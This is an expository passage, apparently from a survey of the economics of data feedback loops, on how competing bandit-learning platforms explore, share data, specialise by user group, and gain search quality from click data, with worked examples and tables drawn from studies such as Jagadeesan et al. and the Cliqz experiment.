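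The theorems also assume that users know which algorithm each firm runs, which is unrealistic. Aridor and colleagues reply that users' beliefs can be wrong, as long as all users share them. This makes the results apply more widely, but it changes their meaning, because a firm could then lose its users just by having a reputation for experimenting on them.

The absence of prices matters more. In the example, the exploring firm needs only one visitor, and could pay that person for the risk of seeing a bad page. Hagiu and Wright's entrant does much the same when it sells below cost. Aridor and colleagues agree that prices might prevent the death spiral, and say their model is about free services funded by advertising. But a free service can pay people to test its options outside the market, as Google already does when it pays human raters to grade pages. Paid testing wouldn't replace clicks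 on billions of different queries, but it could remove the worst options before any user sees them.

Finally, the firms can't react to each other once the contest has started. Aridor and colleagues justify this by pointing out that bandit algorithms are already hard to deploy, a rival's experiments are usually secret, and market shares can change for reasons unrelated to exploration. These are good reasons to think that firms don't adjust their algorithms after every user, but a firm can easily notice that it has nearly the whole market.

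In the example, the greedy firm offers 60% and its rival is stuck at 50%. If the greedy firm showed page B to nine in ten visitors, visitors would expect 51%, so the firm would still keep everyone and would soon learn whether B was better. A firm that cared only about market share would have no reason to do this, since it already has every user. But if it also earned more from satisfied users, it could win the market by not exploring, then start exploring once its rival was no longer a threat.

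## How well users are served when learning platforms compete

The users in Aridor and colleagues' model care only about their own next result. But someone choosing a music service may keep it for years and might put up with a few bad songs now for better recommendations later. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) studies how well competition serves users who look ahead.

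### Users who stay

Two platforms and N users face the same bandit problem, which works like this:

1. Each platform commits to a bandit algorithm.
2. Each user picks a platform and stays on it for good.
3. In every round, the platform's algorithm picks an option for each of its users separately, then learns from all the results it can see.

Each platform sees only its own users' results if data are separate, but both platforms see all users' results if data are pooled. Platforms want as many users as possible, and users want the highest total reward.

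A product has an endogenous network effect if the total reward a user expects rises with the number of users who share its algorithm and data. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that this happens for almost any algorithm when fully patient users face one safe and one risky option, but it doesn't happen for every algorithm in every problem.

The highest R(1) that any algorithm can achieve is the single-user optimum, the most someone could get without anyone else's data. The highest R(N) is the N-user optimum. The user quality level is the utility a user receives when platforms and users are in equilibrium. With only one user, it always equals the single-user optimum, because a platform that offered less would lose that user to a rival. With more users, competition doesn't guarantee the N-user optimum.

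### Two rounds and a risky option

The following two-round example doesn't come from the paper. A safe option gives a reward of 0.5 each round. A risky option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. The risky option's reward is the same for everyone in both rounds, so one trial reveals it.

A lone user who tries the risky option in round 1 expects a reward of 0.4. In round 2, this user keeps the risky option if it succeeded and otherwise plays safe, which gives an expected reward of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The expected total is 1.10, compared with 1.00 for playing safe twice. Trying the risky option lowers the expected reward by 0.1 in round 1 and raises it by 0.2 in round 2.

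If ten users share a platform, one trial adds 0.2 for all of them. Suppose the algorithm tries the risky option on each user with probability q in round 1. Each user then expects

R(10) = 1 − 0.1q + 0.2 × [1 − (1 − q)^10],

where the square bracket is the chance that at least one user tries it.

| Chance of trying the risky option, q | One user alone, R(1) | Ten users together, R(10) |
|---|---|---|
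| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4% | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 7.4% | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| 28% | 1.03 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| 100% | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The best common rule is to try the risky option on each user with a probability of about 28%, which gives everyone about 1.16. The network effect disappears at both ends of the table. A platform that never tries the risky option in round 1 learns nothing, however many users it has. If it tries the option on everyone, each user's own trial reveals the answer, so having more users doesn't help.

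A platform would do even better if it could pick exactly one user to test the option. That user would get 1.10 and the other nine would get 1.20, for an average of 1.19. This is not possible in the model because the algorithm chooses for each user independently.

### Why users stay on a worse platform

Suppose data are separate and all ten users are on a platform that uses the 7.4% rule, so each gets 1.10. A rival offers the 28% rule. Each user would get 1.16 if they all moved, but a user who moved alone would get only 1.03. Even the best rule for a lone user would give that user only 1.10. A platform with all ten users can therefore keep them while giving each anything from 1.10 to the maximum of 1.16.

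Jagadeesan and colleagues prove this more generally. If extra users improve both algorithms, users can't divide between the platforms in equilibrium. To see why, suppose n₁ users are on platform 1, n₂ are on platform 2, and nobody wants to move. Then

R₁(n₁) ≥ R₂(n₂ + 1) and R₂(n₂) ≥ R₁(n₁ + 1).

Since R₂(n₂ + 1) is greater than R₂(n₂), these inequalities imply R₁(n₁) is greater than R₁(n₁ + 1). This would mean an extra user makes platform 1 worse, which contradicts the assumption. So everyone ends up on one platform, and they can all stay on platform 1 as long as R₁(N) is at least R₂(1).

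Suppose both platforms use the same algorithm, and it gives N users at least the single-user optimum. A platform that switches to a better algorithm can't count on attracting anyone, because all the users may be on the other platform and none of them would gain by leaving alone, so neither platform has a reason to switch. If the available algorithms cover a continuous range of quality, every level from the single-user optimum to the N-user optimum can be an equilibrium.

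No equilibrium lies outside this range. If users were getting less than the single-user optimum, the platform with no users could attract them by adopting the best algorithm for a single user. Users also can't get more than the N-user optimum, since that already combines the best algorithm with everyone's data.

The lower limit depends on how platforms and users behave when there are several possible outcomes. Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that a platform judges each algorithm by the fewest users it could end up with. If platforms judged by the most users instead, any algorithm, even one that never explored, could be an equilibrium as long as both platforms used it. The limit can also fail if users choose platforms at random. In the example, if both platforms used the 7.4% rule and each user tossed a coin, the data would be split and each user would expect only about 1.06.

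Where a market falls in the range may depend on which platform enters first. If one platform opens early and gets every user, a later one can attract them only if the first offers less than the single-user optimum. The first platform can therefore offer exactly that optimum, the worst level in the range, and keep everyone. Jagadeesan and colleagues add that a platform concerned about its reputation might offer more, while one that earns extra from recommending certain content might offer less.

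The amount at stake is small in the example because there are only two rounds, but it can be large over many rounds. If an algorithm's regret grows with the square root of the amount of data, a hundred users who share the algorithm each lose only a tenth as much as a lone user would.

### Why pooled data lead to free-riding

When platforms pool their data, users who switch platforms still benefit from what everyone else's results reveal. A large platform can therefore no longer keep users by having more data. Pooling also prevents a platform from keeping users while it tries uncertain options so that everyone can learn from the results.

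Suppose both platforms in the example use the 28% rule, and then one stops trying the risky option in round 1. A user who moves to that platform always gets the safe 0.5 in that round and still has a 95% chance of learning from the other nine users. This user expects 1.19 instead of 1.16. The platform that explores less therefore attracts users, and its rival has to explore less too.

Exploration doesn't fall to zero, because if neither platform tried the risky option, one that did could offer 1.10 instead of 1.00. The platforms settle where a trial is just worth its cost to the person who makes it:

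0.1 = 0.2 × (1 − q)^9.

The last term is the chance that none of the other nine users tries the option. It must equal one half, which gives q = 7.4% and leaves each user with 1.10.

More users wouldn't help. With a thousand users, each would try the risky option so rarely that there would still be a 50% chance that none of the others did. Someone who chose the safe option in round 1 would expect 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.10, the same as before. Free-riding, where users rely on others to try the risky option, cancels all the potential benefit of a larger group.

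Users would all be better off if everyone explored more. Competition between the platforms doesn't solve this problem, because the platforms give each user what that user wants, given what everyone else is doing.

### The link to Bolton and Harris

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, with pooled data, two platforms using the same algorithm are in equilibrium exactly when that algorithm is also an equilibrium of a game without platforms. In that game, N people each choose an algorithm for themselves and see one another's results. Bolton and Harris (1999) had already analysed a very similar game in *Strategic Experimentation*. They treat information as a public good, which everyone can use no matter who produced it.

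In the model, results from the risky option are noisy, so people learn about it gradually. If the group cooperated, everyone would keep using the risky option until confidence in it fell to a certain level, and then everyone would stop. In equilibrium, people instead cut back gradually and explore less than would be best for the group.

Bolton and Harris also found what they call the encouragement effect, which reduces free-riding without removing it. People may explore more now if they expect others to explore later, because exploring now makes the others' information available sooner. The effect can't arise in the two-round example, where nobody has any use for exploration after round 1.

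Users can also keep some of the benefit of pooling when results are noisy. In the example, a user who makes a trial learns everything from it and has no use for other people's results, but when trials are noisy, other people's data help even users who explore. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that fully patient users can then get more than the single-user optimum from pooled data, but less than the N-user optimum. Users who value later rewards less than immediate ones get at least the single-user optimum in the cases studied.

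These results cover only equilibria in which both platforms use the same algorithm. They show that pooling fails to achieve the best outcome in particular problems, but it could still do so in others.

### Does pooling help users?

When users are patient and trials are noisy, pooling data serves users better than the worst equilibrium with separate data, but not as well as the best one. Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that users would do better if platforms kept their data separate and the market were steered towards its best equilibrium than if platforms shared data.

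This comparison is too favourable to separate data. The paper doesn't describe a way to steer the market, and its own argument about entry suggests the worst outcome is a real possibility. A regulator who can't choose the equilibrium needs to compare pooling with what the leading platform would actually offer.

*Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries*, which concerns firms that learn from their machines, gives a more favourable result, in which pooling raises the firms' combined profit when the output price is fixed. The main difference is that, without pooling, two equal firms in that model each learn from only half of the machines, so pooling doubles the data each one learns from. In the model of Jagadeesan and colleagues, one platform already has everyone's data, so pooling adds no information and only changes the incentive to explore.

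*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* proves that sharing data with an exploring algorithm can reduce a greedy algorithm's regret from linear in the number of rounds to constant. The paper also describes a field experiment in which a large recommendation system showed more recent content to users in some countries. Users in other countries started consuming more of it too, although their algorithm hadn't changed, because both algorithms trained on the same data. The experiment doesn't show that competing firms would explore less because of such spillovers.

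### Refusing to share with free-riders

Free-riding is harder to avoid when people can't respond to it. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, point out that in Bolton and Harris's model, people's choices depend only on how promising the risky option currently looks. If choices can also depend on what others did earlier, everyone can threaten to stop exploring once someone free-rides. When learning is gradual and decisions are very frequent, this threat can support the best outcome for the group.

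The threat doesn't work if a single good result shows that an option is better, as in the two-round example, because nobody would then give up that option. The platforms in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model couldn't make such threats anyway, because their algorithms respond only to data about the options.

Another possibility is to withhold data from anyone who doesn't explore. Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour (2026), in *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, design a rule that does this in every round:

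1. Participants first show one another which option they used.
2. Those who used the option assigned to them exchange their results.
3. Anyone who didn't gets no results and has to continue alone.

In the two-round example, a user who was supposed to try the risky option but chose the safe one would learn nothing from the others and get 1.00 instead of 1.10. Barnea and colleagues prove that their rule is an equilibrium and keeps regret close to that of a fully cooperative group. The rule needs no payments, but participants must be able to verify one another's choices and results.

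It's unclear how well this would work between rival platforms. The participants in that model don't compete for customers, so they lose nothing when others improve. A law that required platforms to share data regardless of what their rivals did would also stop them from threatening to withhold it. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) considers firms that do compete for the same customers, and proposes contracts that give every firm the same gain from sharing. Such contracts could make firms more willing to exchange existing data, but equal gains alone don't ensure that firms explore enough.

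### What short-sighted users get

If users care only about the current round, the range of equilibria shrinks to a single level. An algorithm picks its first option before it has any data from users, so the number of other users makes no difference and R(1) equals R(N). Competition then gives users the best result by their own standard.

Jagadeesan and colleagues argue that this agrees with the finding that greedy firms win short-sighted users, since such users want a greedy algorithm. But the two models use different measures of success. In the example, short-sighted users would choose a platform that played safe in round 1. It would learn nothing, so their total reward over both rounds would be 1.00. By that measure competition serves them badly, since a patient user could get more alone.

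Jagadeesan and colleagues also expect the range of outcomes to narrow as users care less about the future, but in the example it doesn't always do so. The range widens slightly, from about 0.065 when users value both rounds equally to 0.070 when they value round 2 half as much as round 1. It disappears only when they value round 2 at 5% or less of round 1.

### If users could switch

The assumption that users never switch fits long contracts better than search engines. It may not matter much when platforms pool their data, because Jagadeesan and colleagues argue that the same equilibria would remain if users could switch every round, provided platforms could also mix their algorithms. They leave the question open for platforms with separate data, partly because it isn't clear what users would know about each platform.

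The example suggests that switching can bring back free-riding even when platforms keep their data to themselves. Suppose one platform tries the risky option on all its users in round 1 and the other plays safe. A user could start on the safe platform and then move to the one that has learned, for a total of 1.20. If everyone did this, the exploring platform would have no users in round 1 and would learn nothing.

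Software could make switching much easier. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models AI agents that compare several platforms' recommendations each time a user asks for something. The platforms can exaggerate how well an item fits the request, and an agent can check only the item its user consumes. If agents don't correct for past exaggeration, there is an equilibrium in which every platform describes every item as perfect, so the agents can do no better than choosing at random.

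Agents that learn how much each platform exaggerates do better, but each extra platform gives them more to check. Zheng and colleagues simulated such agents with platforms that learned how much to exaggerate. In an artificial market, where an item's value ranged from 0 to 1, the average user gained 0.048 compared with staying on one platform. But the average was negative over the first 64 rounds, and about a third of users were still worse off at the end. In a market built from Amazon product data, the average was slightly negative, but too close to zero to tell whether users gained or lost. Items don't improve with use in this model, so it tests easier switching without a data feedback loop.

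### If platforms could charge

This model has no prices either. If it did, a platform with all ten users in the example could pay one of them 0.10 to try the risky option. The trial would add 0.20 for each of the other nine, or 1.80 in total. If each platform kept its own data and could charge for its service, it could easily recover the payment. If platforms pooled their data, users could go to a rival that offered the same benefit without having paid for the trial.

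Prices can even lead to too much exploration. In *Experimentation in Markets*, Bergemann and Välimäki (2000) find that buyers in a single market experiment too much with a new product of unknown quality when everyone can observe its performance. QuantEcon's *Market Diffusion with Two-Sided Learning* explains one reason this can happen in a related model. The established firm also wants to learn about the new product, so it competes less aggressively on price and leaves the entrant with more early customers. In that model, exploration is too high when people are pessimistic about the product and too low when they are optimistic.

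These results are consistent with the free-riding result because the new product belongs to one seller, who can charge more for it if it turns out to be good. In the model of Jagadeesan and colleagues, both platforms can offer the risky option, so with pooled data neither can keep the benefit of discovering that it works.

### When better predictions serve fewer people

Later research has found that competition can fail users even when firms don't have to explore. In *A Market for Accuracy* (2025), each user chooses among the firms whose predictions are correct for them, and welfare is the share of users for whom at least one firm is correct. The market can again have several equilibria with different levels of welfare, and which one it reaches can depend on the firms' initial choices and the order in which they change them.

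Under this rule, data that allow more accurate predictions can leave users worse off when firms compete. Suppose two firms must each give one answer to a group of people they can't tell apart, and "yes" is correct for 60% of them. If both firms say yes, they split the 60% and each serves 30%. A firm that switches to "no" serves the other 40%, so the firms give different answers and everyone finds a correct one. Now suppose better data identify a group in which "yes" is correct for 70%. If both firms say yes, each serves 35% of this group, while a firm that switches to "no" serves only 30%. Both therefore say yes, and 30% of the group find no correct answer. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (2023) studies this kind of effect.

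Giving platforms more models to choose from can also reduce user welfare. In an example from *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026), two platforms start with different AI models and user welfare is 0.85. When a third model becomes available, both platforms adopt it and welfare falls to 0.84, because the new model serves minority groups less well. Adding another platform can reduce welfare too, for instance if platforms choose weaker models to avoid competing directly.

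Competition can still serve users well when no single provider shares their aims. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives conditions under which someone who uses several AI providers can do as well as with one provider that shares their aims completely. Some weighted average of the providers' aims must come close to the user's. This could hold if the providers' aims differed from the user's in different ways, but not if they all differed in the same way, for example because every provider earned money by recommending sponsored products.

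## Learners that see only the users who choose them

In most of the models so far, what a platform learns from one user helps it serve the others. This is less true when users need different things. A platform that wins one group learns to serve that group but may learn little about anyone else. The data feedback loop can then divide a market between specialised platforms instead of tipping it towards one.

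### Traffic and snow

Suppose two map services predict delays. The true delay is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ measures traffic and x₂ measures snow. City drivers meet only traffic, and mountain drivers meet only snow. Each service predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and starts with both weights at zero.

After each trip, the service the driver used takes a gradient step, changing its weights slightly to reduce the squared error on that trip. With step size η, w₁ changes by 2η × error × x₁ and w₂ by 2η × error × x₂, where the error is the true delay minus the prediction.

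If the first service gets only city drivers, with x₁ = 1 on each trip and η = 0.25, its traffic weight rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, approaching the correct value of 1. Its snow weight stays at 0 because x₂ is zero on every trip. The service therefore predicts no delay for a mountain driver in heavy snow, so mountain drivers use the other service, which has learned about snow but not traffic.

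This is overspecialisation, in which a model fits its own users well and everyone else badly because it gets no data from the others. Weights of 1 and 1 would suit everyone, but neither service finds them. A million more city trips wouldn't help, because the earlier formula for learning an average, in which errors shrink as σ²/n, applies only when each new reading comes from the population the service wants to predict.

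For now, every driver has a service that predicts perfectly. The harm appears when it snows in the city, because then x₁ = x₂ = 1 and the delay is 2, but both services predict 1.

A few misplaced users would prevent this. If 5% of mountain drivers used the city service by mistake, it would learn the snow weight too, although more slowly. It could do so because the snow weight doesn't conflict with anything city drivers need.

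### Who supplies the data

Ginart, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Competing AI*, simulated predictors that each learned only from the users who chose them. They compared each contest with one in which the winning predictor received a random person's data instead, to separate the effect of who the users were from the effect of how many there were. Predictors that learned from their own users were less accurate for the population as a whole, and the loss grew as users got better at picking a correct predictor. When four neural networks competed to recognise five hand postures, each became good at one or two postures and poor at the rest. All four used the same method, and they specialised because of chance differences in the few examples they started with.

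More data does not always remove the problem. Ginart and colleagues prove that, with standard linear regression and users who always pick the best predictor, there are populations for which k competing predictors have an average error at least 2k/(k + 1) times that of a single predictor, however long they learn. This bound is a third above the single predictor's error for two competing predictors and almost double it for many.

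A platform can also pay for data from people who would otherwise go elsewhere. In *Competition over data*, Kwon, Ginart and Zou (2022) let 18 predictors offer discounts to users whose cases they predicted with low confidence. With up to 400 purchases each, the predictors' average accuracy on the hand postures rose from 40.5% to 46.4%. But on insurance data, the accuracy of the predictor that users chose fell from 87.5% to 81.4%.

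Buying data had made the predictors more alike. Suppose two services are each right for 60% of people, and everyone can find one that is right for them. If bought data make both services right for the same 80%, the other 20% have no good option. The comparison leaves out what the discounts were worth to users, so it doesn't show that users were worse off overall.

### Why groups separate

*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models a population made up of groups with different needs. Each group gradually moves towards the platforms that predict best for it, and each platform adjusts its model to the users it has. Neither kind of change can raise the total loss (prediction error) that users experience.

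Except in fragile special cases, the market can settle only when all members of each group use the same platform. Suppose a group is split between two platforms that serve it equally well but imperfectly. If slightly more of the group joins one platform, that platform's model adjusts to serve the group better, and the rest of the group switches to it.

This is a network effect within the group, but the same users can make the platform worse for another group. Jagadeesan and colleagues assumed that an extra user always helps when they proved that everyone ends up on one platform. Here, a platform that serves everyone may have to compromise between groups, so a rival could serve one group better. But the rival needs some users to learn from. If its first model is worse than the leader's for every group, and everyone chooses strictly by quality, it gets no data and the leader keeps the market.

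A divided market can also settle on a bad division. In an example adapted from Dean and colleagues, two platforms serve three groups of users. Groups A, B and C make up 40%, 40% and 20% of users, and their ideal settings for the product are 0, 1 and 3.4. A user's loss is the squared distance between their platform's setting and their ideal.

| Groups that share a platform | The two platforms' settings | Loss for A, B and C | Average loss |
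|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 and 3.4 | 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 0.20 |
| B and C | 0 and 1.8 | 0, 0.64, 2.56 | 0.77 |

Both outcomes are stable, although the average loss is almost four times as high in the second as in the first. In the second, group B stays because it is 0.8 away from its own platform's setting and 1 away from the other's. Neither platform has a reason to change, since each has the best setting for its current users.

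Having more platforms helps users on the whole. Dean and colleagues simulated 50 groups of users and repeatedly split one platform into two. Total loss fell as the number of platforms grew, though some groups were worse off after a new platform arrived.

### Learning from one user at a time

Real platforms get data from one user after another, and a step that helps with one user can make the model worse for the next. Su and Dean (2024), in *Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose*, proposed a simple algorithm for this setting, multi-learner streaming gradient descent:

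1. A user arrives and picks a platform.
2. That platform takes one gradient step to reduce its loss on that user, as the map services do.
3. The other platforms' models stay the same.

In Su and Dean's model, users pick the platform that suits them best but sometimes choose at random. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (February 2026) replaces the random choices with loyalty, so that a user goes to a fixed favourite platform with probability τ.

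Random choices between the map services would send some mountain drivers to the city service, which would then learn about snow. Loyalty among city drivers would instead bring it more trips without snow.

Several models that learn at once can cycle without settling, but these settle, again because each gradient step reduces a shared total on average. This total is the loss that users experience on the platforms they pick. A step may also cause some users to switch, but those users find two platforms about equally good, so a small movement of them hardly affects the total. The platforms also shrink their steps over time, fast enough to average out the noise from individual users but slowly enough that learning doesn't stop early. If the weights stay within bounds, the models approach a state where no small change to any of them would reduce the total.

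### The overspecialisation trap

The shared total counts each platform's loss only on its own users. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* also evaluates each model by its average loss over all users. For any τ of at least 1/2, the paper proves that there are markets in which some model has an arbitrarily small average loss, yet one platform is certain to end up with an arbitrarily large one.

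The proof uses two groups with opposite patterns. Suppose the outcome is 9x for 1% of people and −x for the other 99%, where x² averages 1. Each group is loyal to a different platform, and a model predicts the outcome by multiplying x by a single number.

| Model | Multiplier | Loss for the 1% | Loss for the 99% | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 9 | 0 | 100 | 99 |
| Platform 2 | −1 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
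| Best single model | −0.9 | 98 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

When more than half of each group is loyal, no other outcome is possible. If the users who choose by quality were on the opposite platforms from the loyal members of their groups, platform 1 would still have a higher proportion of the 1% group than platform 2. Its model would be closer to what that group needs, so the group's quality-driven users would move there. The quality-driven users of both groups can't all stay on one platform either, because the other platform would have only the loyal members of one group and would fit that group perfectly, so the rest of that group would move to it.

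Everyone in this market gets perfect predictions, while the best single model would fail the 1% almost completely, so the theorem is less alarming for users than it sounds. It does show that a platform can become useless to people who don't use it, which matters if the platform wants to expand or if those people have to move to it.

Weaker loyalty can be worse for users. When τ is below 1/2, the platforms may settle in several different ways, depending on their starting models. Take two equal groups with outcomes x and −x, and let τ = 0.3. The quality-driven users can now settle on the opposite platforms from their groups' loyal members. The platforms' multipliers are then −0.4 and 0.4. Loyal users have a loss of 1.96 and quality-driven users a loss of 0.36, for an average of 0.84, although two platforms could serve everyone with zero loss.

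The paper also ran the algorithm on real data, with τ = 0.3 and groups of similar people loyal to the same platform. The tasks were to predict employment for 38,221 people in Alabama's census data, film ratings for 69,474 MovieLens users, and whether Amazon reviews were positive. In all three tasks, some platforms ended up much less accurate than a model trained on everyone. In one set of census runs, the worst platform predicted correctly for about 47% of the whole population, compared with 79% for the model trained on everyone. On MovieLens, the worst platform's mean squared error was above 5.6, compared with about 2.95 for the model trained on everyone.

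The researchers assigned users' loyalties rather than observing their choices. If people were loyal for reasons unrelated to what they need, such as which phone they had bought, loyal users would be a representative sample of the population and would help a platform avoid the trap.

### Learning from a rival's answers

A platform that can't attract certain users may still be able to find out how a rival would serve them. The paper proposes a remedy called probing, in which a platform takes descriptions of people from the whole population, collects other platforms' predictions for them, and trains on these predictions alongside its own users' data. Some AI developers similarly train models on the outputs of other models.

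The city map service could query the mountain service about snowy trips and learn the missing weight from the responses. The city service needs data on the conditions the mountain service's drivers face, but not on how long their trips took.

The paper proves a limit on a probing platform's average loss over the whole population. With squared errors and enough copied answers, the loss is at most a constant times

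(1 + 1/p)ε + B,

where ε is the loss of the best single model, B is the average squared error of the copied answers, and p is the weight the platform gives them. Probing therefore works only if B is small, which depends on whom the platform asks. The figures below compare no probing with heavy probing by one platform, with τ = 0.7.

| Whose answer the platform copies | What makes the answers good | Census accuracy | MovieLens error |
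|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's favourite platform | Every platform has learned to serve its own loyal users | 60% → 78% | 6.2 → 3.5 |
| A known market leader | The leader predicts well for everyone | 55% → 75% | 5.1 → 3.1 |
| The median of all platforms | More than half are close to the best single model | 52% → 77% | 4.7 → 3.1 |

Probing each person's favourite platform works even if every platform is overspecialised, because the platforms' answers together cover everyone. On the census data, 50 copied answers were enough to reach about 78%. Probing also helped on the Amazon reviews, where each of nine platforms had loyal users from one product category. It still helped when the platform sometimes probed the wrong rival.

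The median is riskier. If two of three map services have learned to use only traffic, the three predictions for a snowy mountain trip with x₂ = 1 are 0, 0 and 1. The median is 0, so a city service that copied it would learn nothing about snow.

Probing can also hurt a platform's existing users. Suppose platform 1 in the example with the 1% group copies correct answers for everyone, with p = 1. Its multiplier falls from 9 to about −0.8. Its average loss over the whole population drops from 99 to 1, but the loss for its own users rises from 0 to 96. The paper notes that a platform that puts its current users first may prefer a small p, but the paper's experiments measure success over the whole population, so they don't separately measure this harm.

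The two map services have no such conflict, since one model can serve everyone. Probing is most useful when a platform lacks information. When groups want conflicting things, the platform also needs a model flexible enough to treat them differently. Copying everyone's answers into an inflexible model can remove a specialist that people relied on.

### Firms that want market share

So far, the platforms have specialised without trying to. In *A Market for Accuracy*, firms choose their models to win as many users as possible. Users pick at random among the firms that are right for them. With two firms, a firm's market share is therefore

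½ × (its accuracy + the share of people for whom it alone is right).

A person whom only one firm gets right adds twice as much to its market share as a person whom both get right, because the firms split the people they both get right. Suppose both firms use the same model, which is right for 80% of people, so each has 40% of the market. One firm then switches to a model that is right for only 70% of people, but these include the 20% whom the old model got wrong, so everyone now has a firm that is right for them. The firm that switched has that 20% to itself and splits another 50% with its rival, so its share rises to 20 + 25 = 45%. Its rival's share also rises, to 55%, because it now has 30% of people to itself.

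One simulation used three firms and data on criminal defendants. The firm that moved first won the largest share, 36%, with a model that was right less than half the time. It was the only correct firm for 28.5% of people. Across the datasets, competition raised the share of people with at least one correct firm by 17% to 64%, compared with a market in which every firm used the most accurate model.

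The paper also proves that when two firms can choose from the same models, neither can have more than twice the other's share in equilibrium. If the gap were larger, the smaller firm would gain by copying its rival's model and taking half of the rival's users. This rules out tipping, but only because the firms have equal access to data and models. A data feedback loop can take that access away from the smaller firm.

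### Finding the right specialist

These gains also depend on users knowing which firm is right for them. If one firm answered yes to every yes-or-no question and another always answered no, one of them would always be correct, but a user who didn't know the answer couldn't tell which. The assumption fits recommendations better, since people can often tell whether they like a song once they hear it.

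Ginart and colleagues found that the best number of predictors depends on how well users choose. In one test on the hand-posture data, users did best with 16 predictors. Having fewer gave users less choice, while having more left each predictor with too little data.

Suppose a single service with everyone's data is right 90% of the time, and two services with half the data each are right 85% of the time, with independent errors. Both are then right in about 72% of cases, and exactly one is right in 25.5%. A user who could always tell which one to trust would get a correct answer about 98% of the time. To do better than they would with the single service, users must pick the correct one in more than about 70% of the cases where only one is right. A user who always keeps the service that came with their phone gets a correct answer 85% of the time, and would be better off if everyone used the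 same service.

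## How much user data improves search results

The second premise of the feedback argument is that more data make the product noticeably better. Researchers have tested it most closely in web search, where they can count clicks, ask people to rate results and, in one case, take data away from a working search engine.

### Popular queries are also easier

*Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) compared queries that have many past clicks with queries that have few, using browser logs of more than 500 billion searches on two large search engines. It measured quality by the click-through rate, the share of result pages on which users click a result. This rate was roughly 20% higher for the queries with the most data.

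Much of that difference probably exists because popular queries tend to be easier, so they would get better results even if search engines learned nothing from their users. Almost everyone who types "facebook" wants the same page, and a search engine could find it without any past clicks. But people who type "new kettle smells of plastic" may want an explanation, a remedy or a refund.

He and colleagues therefore followed queries that started out rare, about 8,000 on one search engine and 10,000 on the other. Each query had fewer than 200 clicks in the first three months of a year but between 1,000 and 2,000 over the whole year. The researchers compared each query's early results with its later ones. On both search engines, the click-through rate rose by about 2 percentage points per 1,000 clicks (margin of error: 1 to 3 points), from starting levels of about 67% and 71%.

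New web pages don't explain the gain, since about 98% of clicks went to pages that the search engine already knew. But the study holds only the query fixed, and the people who type it may change. Early searches for a new film might come from people curious about the cast, and later ones from people who want cinema times. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which had an interest in showing that Google's data gave it an advantage.

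Even a gain of 2 or 3 points can matter, He and colleagues argue, depending on how far apart search engines are to begin with. If a new engine could reach 60% without any user data and established ones reach 70%, that gain would close 20% to 30% of the gap.

### Taking data away from Cliqz

Klein and colleagues were able to change the amount of data directly. Cliqz, a small German search engine that promised its users privacy, ran an experiment for them in April 2020, just before it closed. They describe a search engine's results as

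r = f(q, I, D; θ(D)),

where q is the query, I is the index of web pages, D is the record of past clicks and θ stands for the algorithm's settings, which the firm also adjusts using past clicks. The experiment changed D and kept everything else the same, including θ. It worked like this:

1. Cliqz ranked a week of German queries by popularity and divided them into five groups. The researchers drew 1,000 at random from each.
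2. Cliqz produced results for all 5,000 queries with 12 different amounts of click data, from 100% down to 0.1%. At 10%, a page with ten past clicks for a query counted as having one.
3. The researchers collected Google's and Bing's results for the same queries, without personalisation.
4. Two research assistants and more than 560 online workers rated the top five results for 493 of the queries. They used a scale from 1 (as bad as no results) to 7 (completely satisfied) and didn't know which search engine they were rating.

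The raters saw Cliqz's results at five of the 12 levels. The next table shows how the average rating changed compared with using all of Cliqz's data. It is calculated from estimates in the Klein and colleagues supplement.

| Query group | 50% of the data | 20% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.05 | −0.61 |
| Popular | −0.03 | −0.21 | −0.27 | −0.97 |
| Less popular | −0.05 | −0.33 | −0.66 | −3.14 |
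| Rare | −0.13 | −0.35 | −0.73 | −2.78 |
| Rarest | −0.31 | −0.52 | −0.93 | −2.79 |

For the most popular queries, Cliqz did just as well with a tenth of its data. For the rarest, losing half of the data lowered the rating by 0.31, so quality was still improving with more data when Cliqz used all it had. With 1% of the data, it returned no results for half of the queries.

People typed each of the rarest queries only about once a week, but Cliqz could also use clicks on results for similar queries. For instance, clicks on results for "Lady Gaga best songs" helped it answer "Lady Gaga best hits".

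### Why rare queries decide the matter

With all of its data, Cliqz compared with its larger rivals as follows.

| Query group | Searches per query per week | Share of traffic | Cliqz | Bing | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 72.1 | 11% | 6.13 | 6.40 | 6.32 |
| Popular | 9.8 | 6% | 5.97 | 6.17 | 6.17 |
| Less popular | 3.2 | 10% | 5.94 | 6.08 | 6.16 |
| Rare | 1.2 | 18% | 4.99 | 5.53 | 5.77 |
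| Rarest | 1.0 | 56% | 4.70 | 5.46 | 5.70 |

Google leads Cliqz by only about 0.2 in the three more popular query groups, but by 0.78 and 1.00 in the two rarer groups, which make up 74% of traffic. Weighted by traffic, the rarer groups account for about 93% of Google's overall lead. Bing is level with Google on popular queries and 0.24 behind on rare ones.

A small search engine can therefore learn to answer popular queries nearly as well as Google does, but most of its users' queries are less popular ones.

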